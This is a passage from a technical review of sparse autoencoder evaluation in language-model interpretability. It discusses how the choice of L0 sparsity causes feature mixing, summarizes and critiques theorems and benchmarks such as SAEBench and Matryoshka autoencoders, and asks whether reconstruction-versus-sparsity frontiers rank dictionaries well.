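They then compared the autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 with one they had built by hand from the true features, also limited to an L0 of 5. The trained dictionary was wrong, but its MSE was 2.73, 44% lower than the correct dictionary's 4.88. That is a larger reduction than the one-third gained by replacing ReLU with TopK on Pythia-160M. The correct dictionary had the higher error at every L0 below 11, so anyone who ranked the two by the usual plot in that range would choose the wrong one.

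A much smaller shortfall is enough to reverse the ranking. The blog post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes an earlier version with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. With L0 cut to 4, the correct dictionary had an MSE of 0.53 and the trained one 0.42.

Poor training could also produce wrong latents, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an autoencoder at the correct solution. They used five features with a true L0 of 2 and set the autoencoder's L0 to 1.8. Training still moved it away from the correct solution. When feature 0 was positively correlated with the other four features, their latents each picked up some of feature 0's direction, and when the correlation was negative, they picked up some of the opposite direction. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could similarly contain a small negative amount of the direction for an unrelated topic that rarely appears alongside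 it.

The damage from a low L0 can also persist after L0 rises. In the 50-feature data, an autoencoder whose L0 fell gradually from 20 to 11 during training ended with the correct features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents. If L0 is going to change during training, it seems safer to start high.

### What the two theorems prove

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two results about a simplified autoencoder. It uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, has no biases, and keeps a fixed number *K* of latents on each input. The features are at right angles to one another.

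The first theorem covers two features and *K* = 1. If the features ever occur together, the dictionary with one latent for each feature does not have the lowest possible MSE. The second theorem covers any number of features and latents. If some input contains more than *K* features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, so gradient descent that starts there will move away from it.

The proof tilts latent *i* slightly towards a feature *j* that is sometimes present but left out of the reconstruction. If the tilt has size ε, the slope of the MSE at ε = 0 is

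$$-2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[\,m_i m_j \mid A\,]$$

Here *A* is the event that latent *i* fires and feature *j* is present but its latent does not fire, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the two features' strengths. A small tilt reduces the error in proportion to its size, because it recovers part of the missing feature. It also adds error when feature *j* is absent, but only in proportion to the square of its size. In the two-concept example, tilting only the latent for *a* by 0.1 lowers the MSE from 0.40 to about 0.32 if that latent fires whenever both concepts are present.

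The pressure disappears when event *A* can no longer happen. If every feature present has an active latent, the correct dictionary has zero error, and no other dictionary can have lower error. BatchTopK meets this condition, apart from small fluctuations between batches, when its L0 reaches the true average number of features per input, because it can activate more latents on inputs with more features.

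TopK cannot do this. Suppose the five features in the small experiment were independent, each present on 40% of inputs. The average input would contain exactly two features, but about 32% of inputs would contain more, so a TopK autoencoder with *K* = 2 would leave some features out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK but expect it to behave like BatchTopK. By their theorem, however, removing the pressure under TopK requires setting *K* to the largest number of features on any input, which can be far above the average.

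The theorem also fits the experiments less well than the paper suggests. Strengths are positive, so the slope is negative and a positive tilt reduces the error whatever the correlation. In the opening example, *a* and *b* coincide on 40% of tokens, slightly less than the 49% expected by chance, and tilting them towards each other still reduces the error. Yet the five-feature autoencoders showed no mixing when the correlation was zero, and negative mixing when it was negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the change of sign to the average of $m_i m_j$, but that average can't be negative because every product is positive.

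The decoder's offset probably explains the difference. The theorem's autoencoder has no offset, but the trained ones do, and an offset can supply the average of whatever the latents leave out. Latent *i* then only needs to correct for how much more or less often than usual feature *j* is missing when *i* fires, which depends on the correlation. If this is right, the correct dictionary loses in practice mainly when features are correlated. This condition usually holds in language, where most concepts are correlated with many others.

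### Measuring mixing without knowing the features

A language model's true features are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions should overlap. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

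In the five-feature case, suppose four latents each contain 0.3 of feature 0's direction and the fifth is feature 0 itself. Each of the four has a cosine of 0.3 with the fifth and 0.09 with the other three. The average over all ten pairs is 0.17, compared with 0 for the correct dictionary. The formula takes absolute values because negative mixing would turn the cosines of 0.3 into −0.3, which would partly cancel the others.

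On the 50-feature data, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when the 50 features were in only 40 dimensions and so could not all be at right angles to each other.

The supporting theorem proves only that adding a shared feature to two or more latents raises the average overlap if the true features are at right angles. It does not prove that the lowest overlap occurs at the true L0. Real features could also overlap, for example if a model gives "cat" and "dog" similar directions. The correct dictionary would then have a higher overlap score than one with artificially separated latents.

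The correct L0 also depends on the width. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, an autoencoder should represent the 25 most common features, which have a combined L0 of 7.6. The overlap was lowest and the latents were cleanest near 7.6. The latents still contained traces of the 25 features that had no latent, so a correct L0 cannot fully compensate for a dictionary that is too narrow.

### Why JumpReLU settled near the right value

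With BatchTopK, a researcher has to try several values of L0 to find the best one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained JumpReLU autoencoders on the 50-feature data, using Anthropic's 2025 method, and varied the sparsity coefficient λ. L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of λ, and the overlap between directions was also lowest there.

A gap in the encoder's scores may explain this. The features in these data have strengths around 1 when present and exactly 0 when absent, so a correct encoder produces few scores in between. A threshold anywhere in the gap gives the same L0, so raising λ changes little until the penalty is large enough to justify dropping features that are present.

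If so, a similar plateau in a language model would be good evidence for a true L0, but a plateau may not appear. Feature strengths in a real model may run continuously down to zero, in which case L0 would change steadily with λ.

### The search in Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso next trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained three seeds at each L0, each on 500 million tokens. They measured the overlap between directions and ran a sparse probing benchmark of more than 100 tasks, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a labelled concept from a handful of latents.

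On both models, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200. Below that, the overlap between directions rose sharply, as it had in the artificial data. On Llama the overlap had a clear minimum. On Gemma it was almost flat over a long range above 200, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. The paper therefore recommends looking for the "elbow", the point just before the overlap jumps at low L0, instead of the exact minimum.

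A third set of autoencoders, trained on layer 12 of Gemma with 1 billion tokens, included both BatchTopK and JumpReLU models. Overlap was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At higher L0, JumpReLU also did much better than BatchTopK at probing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds let each latent stay near its own best setting.

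One result suggests that no single L0 suits every latent. Activations were projected onto the BatchTopK directions, and clean latents were expected to give mostly small values. At an L0 of 750, the small values clustered even more tightly around zero than at 200, but a new group of very large values appeared. The paper interprets this as a sign that L0 was still too low for some latents and already too high for others.

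The probing peak at 200 is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the overlap measure, but it may partly reflect a balance between missed features and false activations. In *SynthSAEBench*, which the same two researchers built, a higher L0 made latents catch more occurrences of their features but also fire more often when the features were absent. A score that combines both kinds of error will peak where they balance, even if the directions hardly change.

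Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state several limits themselves:

- The overlap measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one, and it matches probing imperfectly at high L0.
- They tested only a few layers of two small models.
- They considered only features that are single directions, with simple correlations.
- A method that adjusts L0 automatically during training worked very well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

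They advise using the overlap alongside other tests where possible, and think it is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where labelled probing tasks may not exist.

If an L0 of 200 is roughly right, most published dictionaries are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that public autoencoders with an L0 below 100 are very common. Many frontier plots also concentrate on L0 values between 20 and 200, where more mixing could lower the error. Comparing dictionaries at a higher L0 would reduce this problem but make the plot less informative, because Karvonen and colleagues found that most designs reconstruct about equally well between 100 and 500.

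None of this shows that the gains from gated, TopK or JumpReLU autoencoders came from mixing. All designs are under the same pressure to mix at a given L0, and nobody knows how much each one does.

### Mixing as a third axis

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, place the same problem in information theory. Like description length, their approach treats the active latents as a message, but it ignores the number of bits per latent. The rate *R* is simply L0, and the distortion *D* is the MSE. They argue that ranking by these two quantities alone leaves out a third, polysemanticity, which they define as

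$$P = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(1-\max_{\ell}\cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big)$$

where $v_\ell$ is the true direction of concept ℓ. A latent that points exactly at one concept contributes 0. In the two-concept example, each tilted latent contributes 0.2, and a latent along the sum would contribute 0.5. The measure says nothing about coverage, so a dictionary that repeats one correct direction a thousand times also has a *P* of 0.

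Their most general theorem concerns the lowest L0 that any autoencoder in some class can reach while keeping its MSE and polysemanticity within set limits. Relaxing the limit on polysemanticity can never raise this minimum, or the lowest MSE at a given L0, because every autoencoder that met the stricter limit also meets the looser one.

The theorem holds for any data and any design, but that generality also makes it not very informative. It would be equally true if *P* measured something irrelevant to interpretability. It also allows for a clean dictionary with no loss of sparsity or accuracy, as in the 50-feature data at an L0 of 11. The paper sometimes overstates the theorem as proof that less mixing must reduce sparsity or accuracy.

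To calculate the price, Mencattini and colleagues add assumptions. Concepts are at right angles to one another, have length one, and are either fully present or absent. The autoencoder has no offset, and each reconstruction either includes a concept at full strength or leaves it out. Suppose an input contains the set of concepts *S*, and a monosemantic dictionary, one with *P* = 0, reconstructs a subset $\hat S$ of them, using one latent for each. It uses $|\hat S|$ latents, and each missing concept adds 1 to the squared error. The error is therefore $|S|-|\hat S|$, and averaging over inputs gives

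$$D + R = \mathbb{E}\,|S|$$

The right side is the true L0. For a monosemantic dictionary, each active latent removed adds exactly 1 to the MSE.

In the two-concept example, the correct dictionary has *R* = 1 and *D* = 0.4 with one latent per token, and *R* = 1.4 and *D* = 0 with two, so *R* + *D* is 1.4 in both cases. The tilted dictionary has *R* = 1 and *D* = 0.2, which adds up to only 1.2 because it mixes the concepts. To match its error, the correct dictionary would need an L0 of 1.2, or 20% more active latents. Mencattini and colleagues call this kind of difference the rate tax. Their theorem assumes that no monosemantic dictionary can match the best mixed one within the same L0 limit, and gives a lower bound on the L0 that a monosemantic dictionary needs to match it.

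The law also roughly explains Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's numbers. When the true L0 is 11 and the dictionary's L0 is 5, it predicts an MSE of 6 for the correct dictionary, but they measured 4.88. Strengths in their data vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and BatchTopK drops the weakest activations first, so the six features it drops have an average squared strength of about 0.8, which gives an MSE of 4.8. By the same calculation, the correct dictionary would need an L0 of about 7 to match the trained dictionary's error at an L0 of 5.

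The law fails if concepts overlap. If a reconstruction leaves out two concepts with a cosine of 0.5, the squared error is 3 instead of 2. The results therefore differ in how far they extend beyond the simplified model:

| Result | Needs concepts at right angles? | Needs zero-one codes? |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing more mixing never raises the lowest possible L0 or MSE | No | No |
| For a monosemantic dictionary, MSE plus L0 equals the true L0 | Yes | Yes |
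| The lower bound on the extra L0 that a monosemantic dictionary needs | Yes | Yes |
| The exact conditions for merging concepts, below | Yes | Yes |

### When merging pays

Mencattini and colleagues also work out when it helps to merge two concepts. Suppose there are three concepts, *i*, *j* and *k*, but only two latents, and both latents may be active at once. The best monosemantic dictionary represents *j* and *k* and leaves out *i*, the rarest. An alternative replaces the latent for *j* with a joint latent for *i* and *j*, which fires only when both are present.

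The joint latent removes an error of 1 whenever *i* and *j* occur together, because the reconstruction now includes *i*. It adds an error of 1 whenever *j* occurs without *i*. Merging therefore lowers the MSE if *i* is present on more than half of the inputs that contain *j*:

$$P(i \mid j) > \tfrac12$$

If *j* is present on 20% of inputs and *i* is also present on 60% of those, merging removes 0.12 from the MSE and adds 0.08, for a net drop of 0.04.

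Mencattini and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence drives mixing and that correlation, which earlier work emphasised, is at best a rough guide. They are right that the condition does not include correlation. If all three concepts are independent and each is present on 60% of inputs, merging is advantageous even though the correlation is zero. If *i* is present on 1% of all inputs but on 40% of those with *j*, the correlation can be strong and merging is still not advantageous.

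But the distinction matters less for sparse concepts. Since *i* is the rarest of the three, merging at zero correlation requires every concept to be present on more than half of the inputs. If *i* is rare, it can accompany *j* more than half of the time only if the two are positively correlated. The zero-one assumption also rules out the small amounts of mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's second theorem describes. A trained autoencoder can tilt a latent slightly even when concepts co-occur much less often than merging requires.

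In an experiment outside these assumptions, Mencattini and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on 20 concepts in a six-dimensional space, varying the penalty on polysemanticity. Less polysemantic dictionaries had a worse curve of L0 against MSE. Twenty directions can't all be at right angles in six dimensions, so the trade-off evidently doesn't depend on the concepts being orthogonal. But the inputs contained only about 0.6 concepts on average and the autoencoders could use between one and eight latents, so a shortage of active latents is unlikely to be the main cause of the trade-off.

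They also conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising L0 or MSE requires different training data, not a different architecture or optimiser. This conclusion holds only for an autoencoder that is already optimal for its width and design. A badly trained autoencoder can improve on all three measures at once, and a wider one may not need to merge concepts.

### Other tests on artificial data

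The theorems describe the best possible autoencoders, which training may not find. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Inputs contained four to eight features on average. In some settings, many features came in pairs in which one never occurred without the other, a pattern that theory predicts will lead to merging.

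None of the 200 autoencoders recovered all the features, and none merged a pair of them. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but the typical true feature had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference, and neither did using the small random batches that researchers normally use, in 3,300 further runs.

These autoencoders had far too many active latents, roughly 75 to 120 per input, which made their codes 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. The space has only 64 dimensions, so that many latents can easily reconstruct an input almost perfectly, whatever their directions. Plascencia counted even extremely weak activations, which raises these numbers. The result agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a high L0 also gives wrong features. In this range the plot would rank the dictionaries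 correctly, because the correct one would have a much lower L0 at about the same error. But none of the five penalties tested brought L0 close to the true value, so the plateau seen with JumpReLU is not a general property of training with a sparsity penalty.

Setting L0 correctly is not always enough either. Three of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered few features even with the correct L0 and width. Their features overlapped, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main experiment kept all features at right angles. Overlap probably makes recovery much harder.

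*SynthSAEBench* is closer to a real model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among the features, and a true L0 of 34. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each value.

No design recovered the features perfectly at any L0, even above 34. Matching pursuit autoencoders explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. Matryoshka autoencoders were the best at recovering features, although their reconstructions were poor. Strengthening the correlations between features raised the variance explained and slightly lowered how accurately latents detected features, as expected if autoencoders exploit correlations to reduce their error.

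Packing the features into fewer dimensions further widened the gap between reconstruction and feature recovery for matching pursuit, which explained more variance but recovered the features less well. Its more powerful encoder apparently used accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction. A dictionary with wrong features can therefore score best on the plot even when L0 is at or above the true value, at least if the dictionary is too narrow to hold every feature.

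### Does a language model have a true L0?

The argument works only if some fact about the model determines the correct L0. Peng and colleagues make the best case that such a fact could exist. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most *K* features from a fixed set, that the features' directions are distinct enough to tell apart, and that all combinations of *K* features occur with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with a smaller maximum number of active latents. Any exact dictionary with fewer latents in total needs at least 2*K* active latents on some input.

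They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature will still approximately recover the most common ones, if its sparsity is set appropriately and the data meet certain conditions. In their simulations, the sparsity mattered but did not have to be exact.

If this is right, dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different texts, should share many latents. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In dictionaries with around 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. Mixtures depend on which features occur together in the training text, so latents shared across different kinds of text are less likely to be mixtures.

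This is good evidence that some directions are stable, but it does not establish a true L0. Peng and colleagues say their theorem does not prove that such features exist. Their *K* is also a maximum, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's true L0 is an average. Finally, an embedding of a whole text may behave differently from the activation of a single token.

A true L0 also requires a clear difference between a feature that is weakly present and one that is absent. Suppose the strongest feature on a token has a strength of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3, and so on. Ten features then have a strength of at least 0.1 and a hundred have at least 0.01, so the number of features "present" depends on the threshold we choose.

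In such a model, the pressure to mix would weaken gradually as L0 rises, without stopping at any particular value, because the slope in the second theorem is proportional to the strength of the features left out, and a higher L0 leaves out only weaker ones. The smooth curves from real models look more like this than like the 50-feature data, where the correct dictionary's error reaches zero at an L0 of 11. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a knee in their curve and found none. The long flat stretch in Gemma's overlap curve is also consistent with gradual weakening. An L0 of 20 could still be much worse than 200, but there might be no reason to prefer 200 to 300.

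Some concepts may not be single directions. Researchers have found concepts that language models arrange in a circle, and a circle has no unique L0 because no single dictionary for it is the correct one. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at a time. Sixteen evenly spaced latents need only one active at a time but leave a small error.

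*SynthSAEBench* lists two broader alternatives. In one, a feature fills a curved surface. In the other, the model's attention mechanism produces activations that lie within polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces and corners. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to build artificial data of both kinds but expect dictionaries for curved features to be hard to evaluate.

The exact results would not carry over to these cases, because both the law for monosemantic dictionaries and the proof that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum start from a list of true directions. The general theorem would still hold for any measure of mixing anyone could define. The basic incentive would probably remain too, since a dictionary with too few active latents can still reduce its squared error by combining things that tend to occur together. But without a list of true directions, researchers would need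 another way to decide which combinations are mistakes.

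## Whether dictionaries ahead on the frontier are better in other ways

Researchers who want to check the frontier's ranking on a real language model need another measure of dictionary quality. For example, they can test whether people understand the latents, or whether switching off a few latents removes one concept and leaves the others intact.

In the 2024 paper on gated autoencoders, raters who did not know which design each latent came from scored gated latents 0.13 points higher than baseline latents on a scale from 0 to 2. The difference was not statistically significant, though the study may have been too small to detect a real difference of that size. Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents for the same fidelity, so a large gain on the frontier came with a small gain in ratings or none.

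Ratings by language models have the same problem. Karvonen and colleagues note that it has been hard to tell designs apart by these ratings. They cite a 2024 comparison by Anthropic in which most of the newer designs did about equally well, and better than the standard ReLU design.

### Eight tests on over 200 autoencoders

SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in full in 2025, has one test of reconstruction and seven tests of other qualities. The main results are for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The last column shows where Matryoshka autoencoders, described below, did best in the usual range of L0.

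| Test | Question | Matryoshka best? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the language model still predict well from the reconstructions? | No |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model predict which texts activate a latent from a description of it? | No |
| Sparse probing | Can a classifier detect a labelled concept from a single latent? | Yes |
| Absorption | Does the main latent for a concept fire on every example of it? | Yes |
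| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Does switching off the latents for gender stop a classifier from using gender to guess a profession? | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does switching off the latents for one class harm only that class's classifier? | Yes |
| RAVEL | Can an edit move Paris to Japan while its language stays French? | Yes |
| Unlearning | Can an edit remove dangerous biology knowledge and spare other subjects? | No |

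At L0 values below 100, the order on loss recovered, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. ReLU autoencoders also did worse than every other design on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, so the large improvement from ReLU to the 2024 designs seems to have brought other benefits too. However, ReLU dictionaries with an L0 above 200 had the best sparse probing scores.

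Among the higher-ranked dictionaries, rank is a much weaker guide to other qualities. In a March 2025 update, Karvonen and colleagues wrote that TopK, BatchTopK, p-annealing, gated and JumpReLU autoencoders were often hard to tell apart on their tests. The differences that did appear did not always match the frontier ranking. For example, p-annealing consistently beat gated autoencoders on absorption, although gated autoencoders recovered more of the loss.

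Increasing width shows more clearly that latents can get worse as the curve improves. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved, but absorption worsened for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores also fell for most designs. The SCR test switches off a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a wider dictionary, but scores still fell with width when the researchers varied this number from 5 to 500. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which go up to a million latents, absorption, SCR and TPP all got worse with width.

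These tests cover few concepts, and Chanin later found that many of the scores could not reliably distinguish similar autoencoders. Training quality can also reverse a result. In the first release of SAEBench, ReLU autoencoders seemed to have less absorption than other designs. After the team improved the training, the ReLU autoencoders had the most absorption. The team believes that a large number of dead latents had caused the earlier result.

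### Matryoshka dictionaries

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. Each smaller dictionary is the first part, or prefix, of the next one and must reconstruct the activation without the later latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used five sizes for Gemma 2 2B:

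$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2 \qquad m = 2{,}048,\ 6{,}144,\ 14{,}336,\ 30{,}720,\ 65{,}536$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. The full loss also includes the usual auxiliary term for dead latents.

The design aims to prevent absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead. In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name fired instead.

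Absorption lowers L0 without raising the error. Suppose the activation for "Lily" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, *g* for female words and *s* for this particular name. Two dictionaries can both reconstruct it perfectly:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | *g*, fires on all female words | *g*, fires on all female words except "Lily" |
| Specific latent | *s* | *g* + *s* |
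| Latents active on "Lily" | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error with both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error with the general latent alone | 1 | 2 |

If "Lily" makes up 1% of tokens, absorption lowers L0 by 0.01 without increasing error, so it looks better on the usual plot. The Matryoshka loss also includes the last row if the general latent is in a smaller prefix than the specific one. Absorption then adds 1 to the loss on every "Lily" token, which pushes training towards keeping the general latent active.

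Bussmann and colleagues compared their autoencoders with the SAEBench ones, using the same data in the same order. At a width of 65,536 and an L0 of 40, the results were as follows:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The last two rows come from a test of whether latents detect the first letter of a word. The Matryoshka autoencoder had about 7% more reconstruction error but only a tenth of the absorption. At higher L0, the two designs damaged the language model's predictions by similar amounts, even though Matryoshka still explained slightly less of the variance. Automated interpretability scores were about equal.

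This is the strongest evidence from a real language model that a dictionary that is behind on the frontier can be the better choice. It agrees with *SynthSAEBench*, where Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the true features best.

The advantage often disappeared at L0 values above 200, and the SCR advantage did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M. Training also took about 50% longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the design does not guarantee that the same useful latents appear in every run or at every level of sparsity.

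### Loss and recovery in a toy model

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, from July 2026, compares TopK and L1 autoencoders on a toy model with known features. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, and each feature is present on 5% of inputs. It represents 22 of them well and drops the other ten. The autoencoders had 128 latents, and a feature counted as recovered if some direction in the dictionary had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with it. The table gives averages over three seeds:

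| Design | L0 | Reconstruction loss | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| L1 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| L1 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| TopK | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |

TopK's lead over L1 in reconstruction was a poor predictor of its lead in feature recovery. At L0 values from 9 to 13, TopK had roughly a tenth of L1's loss but recovered no more features. Recovery fell along a similar curve for both designs as L0 rose. At an L0 of about 4, TopK's loss was about 25% lower than L1's, but it recovered every feature while L1 recovered 77%.

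The tenfold gap comes from an unrealistic range of 9 to 13 active latents. The activations have only 8 dimensions, so that many latents can reconstruct them almost perfectly whichever features they represent. The recovery figures also seem unstable. When the author retrained the TopK autoencoder with *k* = 13 under stricter control of numerical noise, it recovered 18 of the 22 features, up from about two or three in the original runs. This greatly weakens the evidence that dense TopK dictionaries recover few features, though the paper describes it as a change in the exact counts.

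A latent can also match a feature's direction without detecting the feature. In the retrained autoencoders, two of the 22 recovered features at *k* = 4 and three of the 18 at *k* = 13 had a matching latent that never fired when the feature was present alone. At *k* = 4, both cases involved a pair of features with opposite directions. The comparison ignored the sign of the cosine, so it matched one latent to both features, although the latent could fire for only one of them.

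### What each architecture can detect

Different designs may also recover different concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that every encoder's design rests on an implicit assumption about how concepts are arranged, and that the encoder misses concepts that don't fit it.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries passes a threshold, so it fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent's value must also be among the k largest, so it can isolate concepts that differ in angle. But TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

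For example, suppose four concepts lie in a plane at (1, 0), (2, 2), (2, −2) and (−2, 0). The point (1, 0) lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so no straight line can separate it from them. Any ReLU or JumpReLU latent that fires on it must also fire on at least one other concept. A TopK encoder with *k* = 1 and one latent pointing toward each concept separates all four, because each point scores highest on its own direction.

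Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored latents by F1, which combines the share of a latent's activations that fall on the concept with the share of the concept's points that activate the latent. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most about 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK latents scored about the same on both, but not very well on either.

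Another experiment used five clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more latents on the more complex clusters and passed 80% on nearly all of them. BatchTopK should also avoid much of this problem because it lets the number of active latents vary.

If the argument is right, two designs with the same L0 and error could capture different concepts, and switching between them could reveal some concepts and hide others. This inference is reasonable, but the main experiments compare designs over a range of settings instead of pairing autoencoders with equal L0 and error. The experiments also use concepts that never occur together, whereas concepts in a typical sentence do, and the dictionaries for real images had only 200 latents.

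### Whether the other measures can be trusted

A disagreement between the frontier and another measure could mean that the other measure is wrong. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine SAEBench scores on public TopK and ReLU autoencoders for Gemma, using their theorem about polysemanticity. They looked at pairs in which one autoencoder dominated the other on L0 and MSE. By their reasoning, the autoencoder that is ahead has less room to keep its latents clean, so a faithful measure should rate it as more polysemantic. They counted how often each score pointed the other way and rated the leading autoencoder as cleaner:

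| Score | TopK pairs | ReLU pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 89% | 99% |
| Unlearning | 76% | 79% |
| Disentanglement | 73% | 86% |
| SCR | 61% | 86% |
| TPP | 53% | 86% |
| Isolation | 52% | 78% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

A faithful measure would score 0%, and a random one would score 50%. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no common measure clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that automated interpretability, the most expensive measure, does worst.

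A high percentage on the test does not show that a measure is unfaithful, because the theorem covers only the best possible autoencoders. Two real autoencoders can easily break the pattern if one is better trained.

In the same data, when one TopK autoencoder was ahead of another on the frontier, it also had the better automated interpretability score in 89% of pairs. It did better on TPP, isolation and absorption in only about half of pairs, and it usually did worse on sparse probing. Among ReLU autoencoders, the one ahead usually did better on eight of the nine scores. At a fixed width and amount of training, lower L0 normally brings higher error, so many of these pairs probably differ in width or training. These comparisons are therefore little help in choosing between designs.

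Automated interpretability is the score that agrees best with the frontier, but a good score shows only that someone can describe when a latent fires, not that the latent reflects anything the model has learned. When Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights, latents from the trained model scored only slightly higher. Sparse probing and SCR separated the two models much more clearly.

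In October 2026, Zhang and Wang proposed a stricter test. A language model reads a description of a latent and ranks three texts, one each from the low end, middle and top of the latent's range, by how strongly they activate it. Random guessing gets the full order right one time in six. To check the test, they wrote false descriptions for 80 artificial latents by swapping medium and high activations. The correct description scored higher than the false one for all 80 latents on the new test, but for at most 22 on tests that check only whether a latent fires.

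They applied it to over 600 autoencoders and sorted the latents by their average share of the total strength on a token. Latents in the top quarter had an average accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The table lists the designs in SAEBench's order on loss recovered at low L0:

| Design | Accuracy, top quarter | Accuracy, other latents |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 67.4% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.3% |
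| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 65.6% |
| P-annealing | 67.1% | 70.2% |
| ReLU | 60.5% | 61.6% |

Rank on the frontier is almost unrelated to accuracy. P-annealing ranks second to last but has the most predictable latents in both groups. The comparison is rough because the autoencoders were not matched for L0, and the gated and JumpReLU ones had especially high L0.

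Zhang and Wang also found a kind of redundancy, which they call feature sharding, that cannot be detected from L0 or reconstruction error. Several latents share nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. If colour has a separate latent for each of ten contexts, only one fires at a time, so L0 and reconstruction error are the same as with a single colour latent. A person studying the dictionary would find ten narrow latents and no general one. Among pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions.

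### The case for the frontier

Supporters of ranking dictionaries by the frontier argue that a dictionary that reconstructs badly is at best a partial account of the model's activity, however clear its latents are. Zhang and Wang accept this, and list five properties that a good dictionary needs. Two are completeness, which they measure by reconstruction, and sparsity, which they measure by L0. The other three are that latents do not duplicate one another, that each represents a single concept, and that none are dead.

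Karvonen and colleagues likewise call the curve "necessary but not sufficient". They credit the pursuit of better reconstruction at a given sparsity with producing interpretable latents, and they still consider progress on the curve valuable. They object to treating small gains as evidence of better representations or more useful dictionaries.

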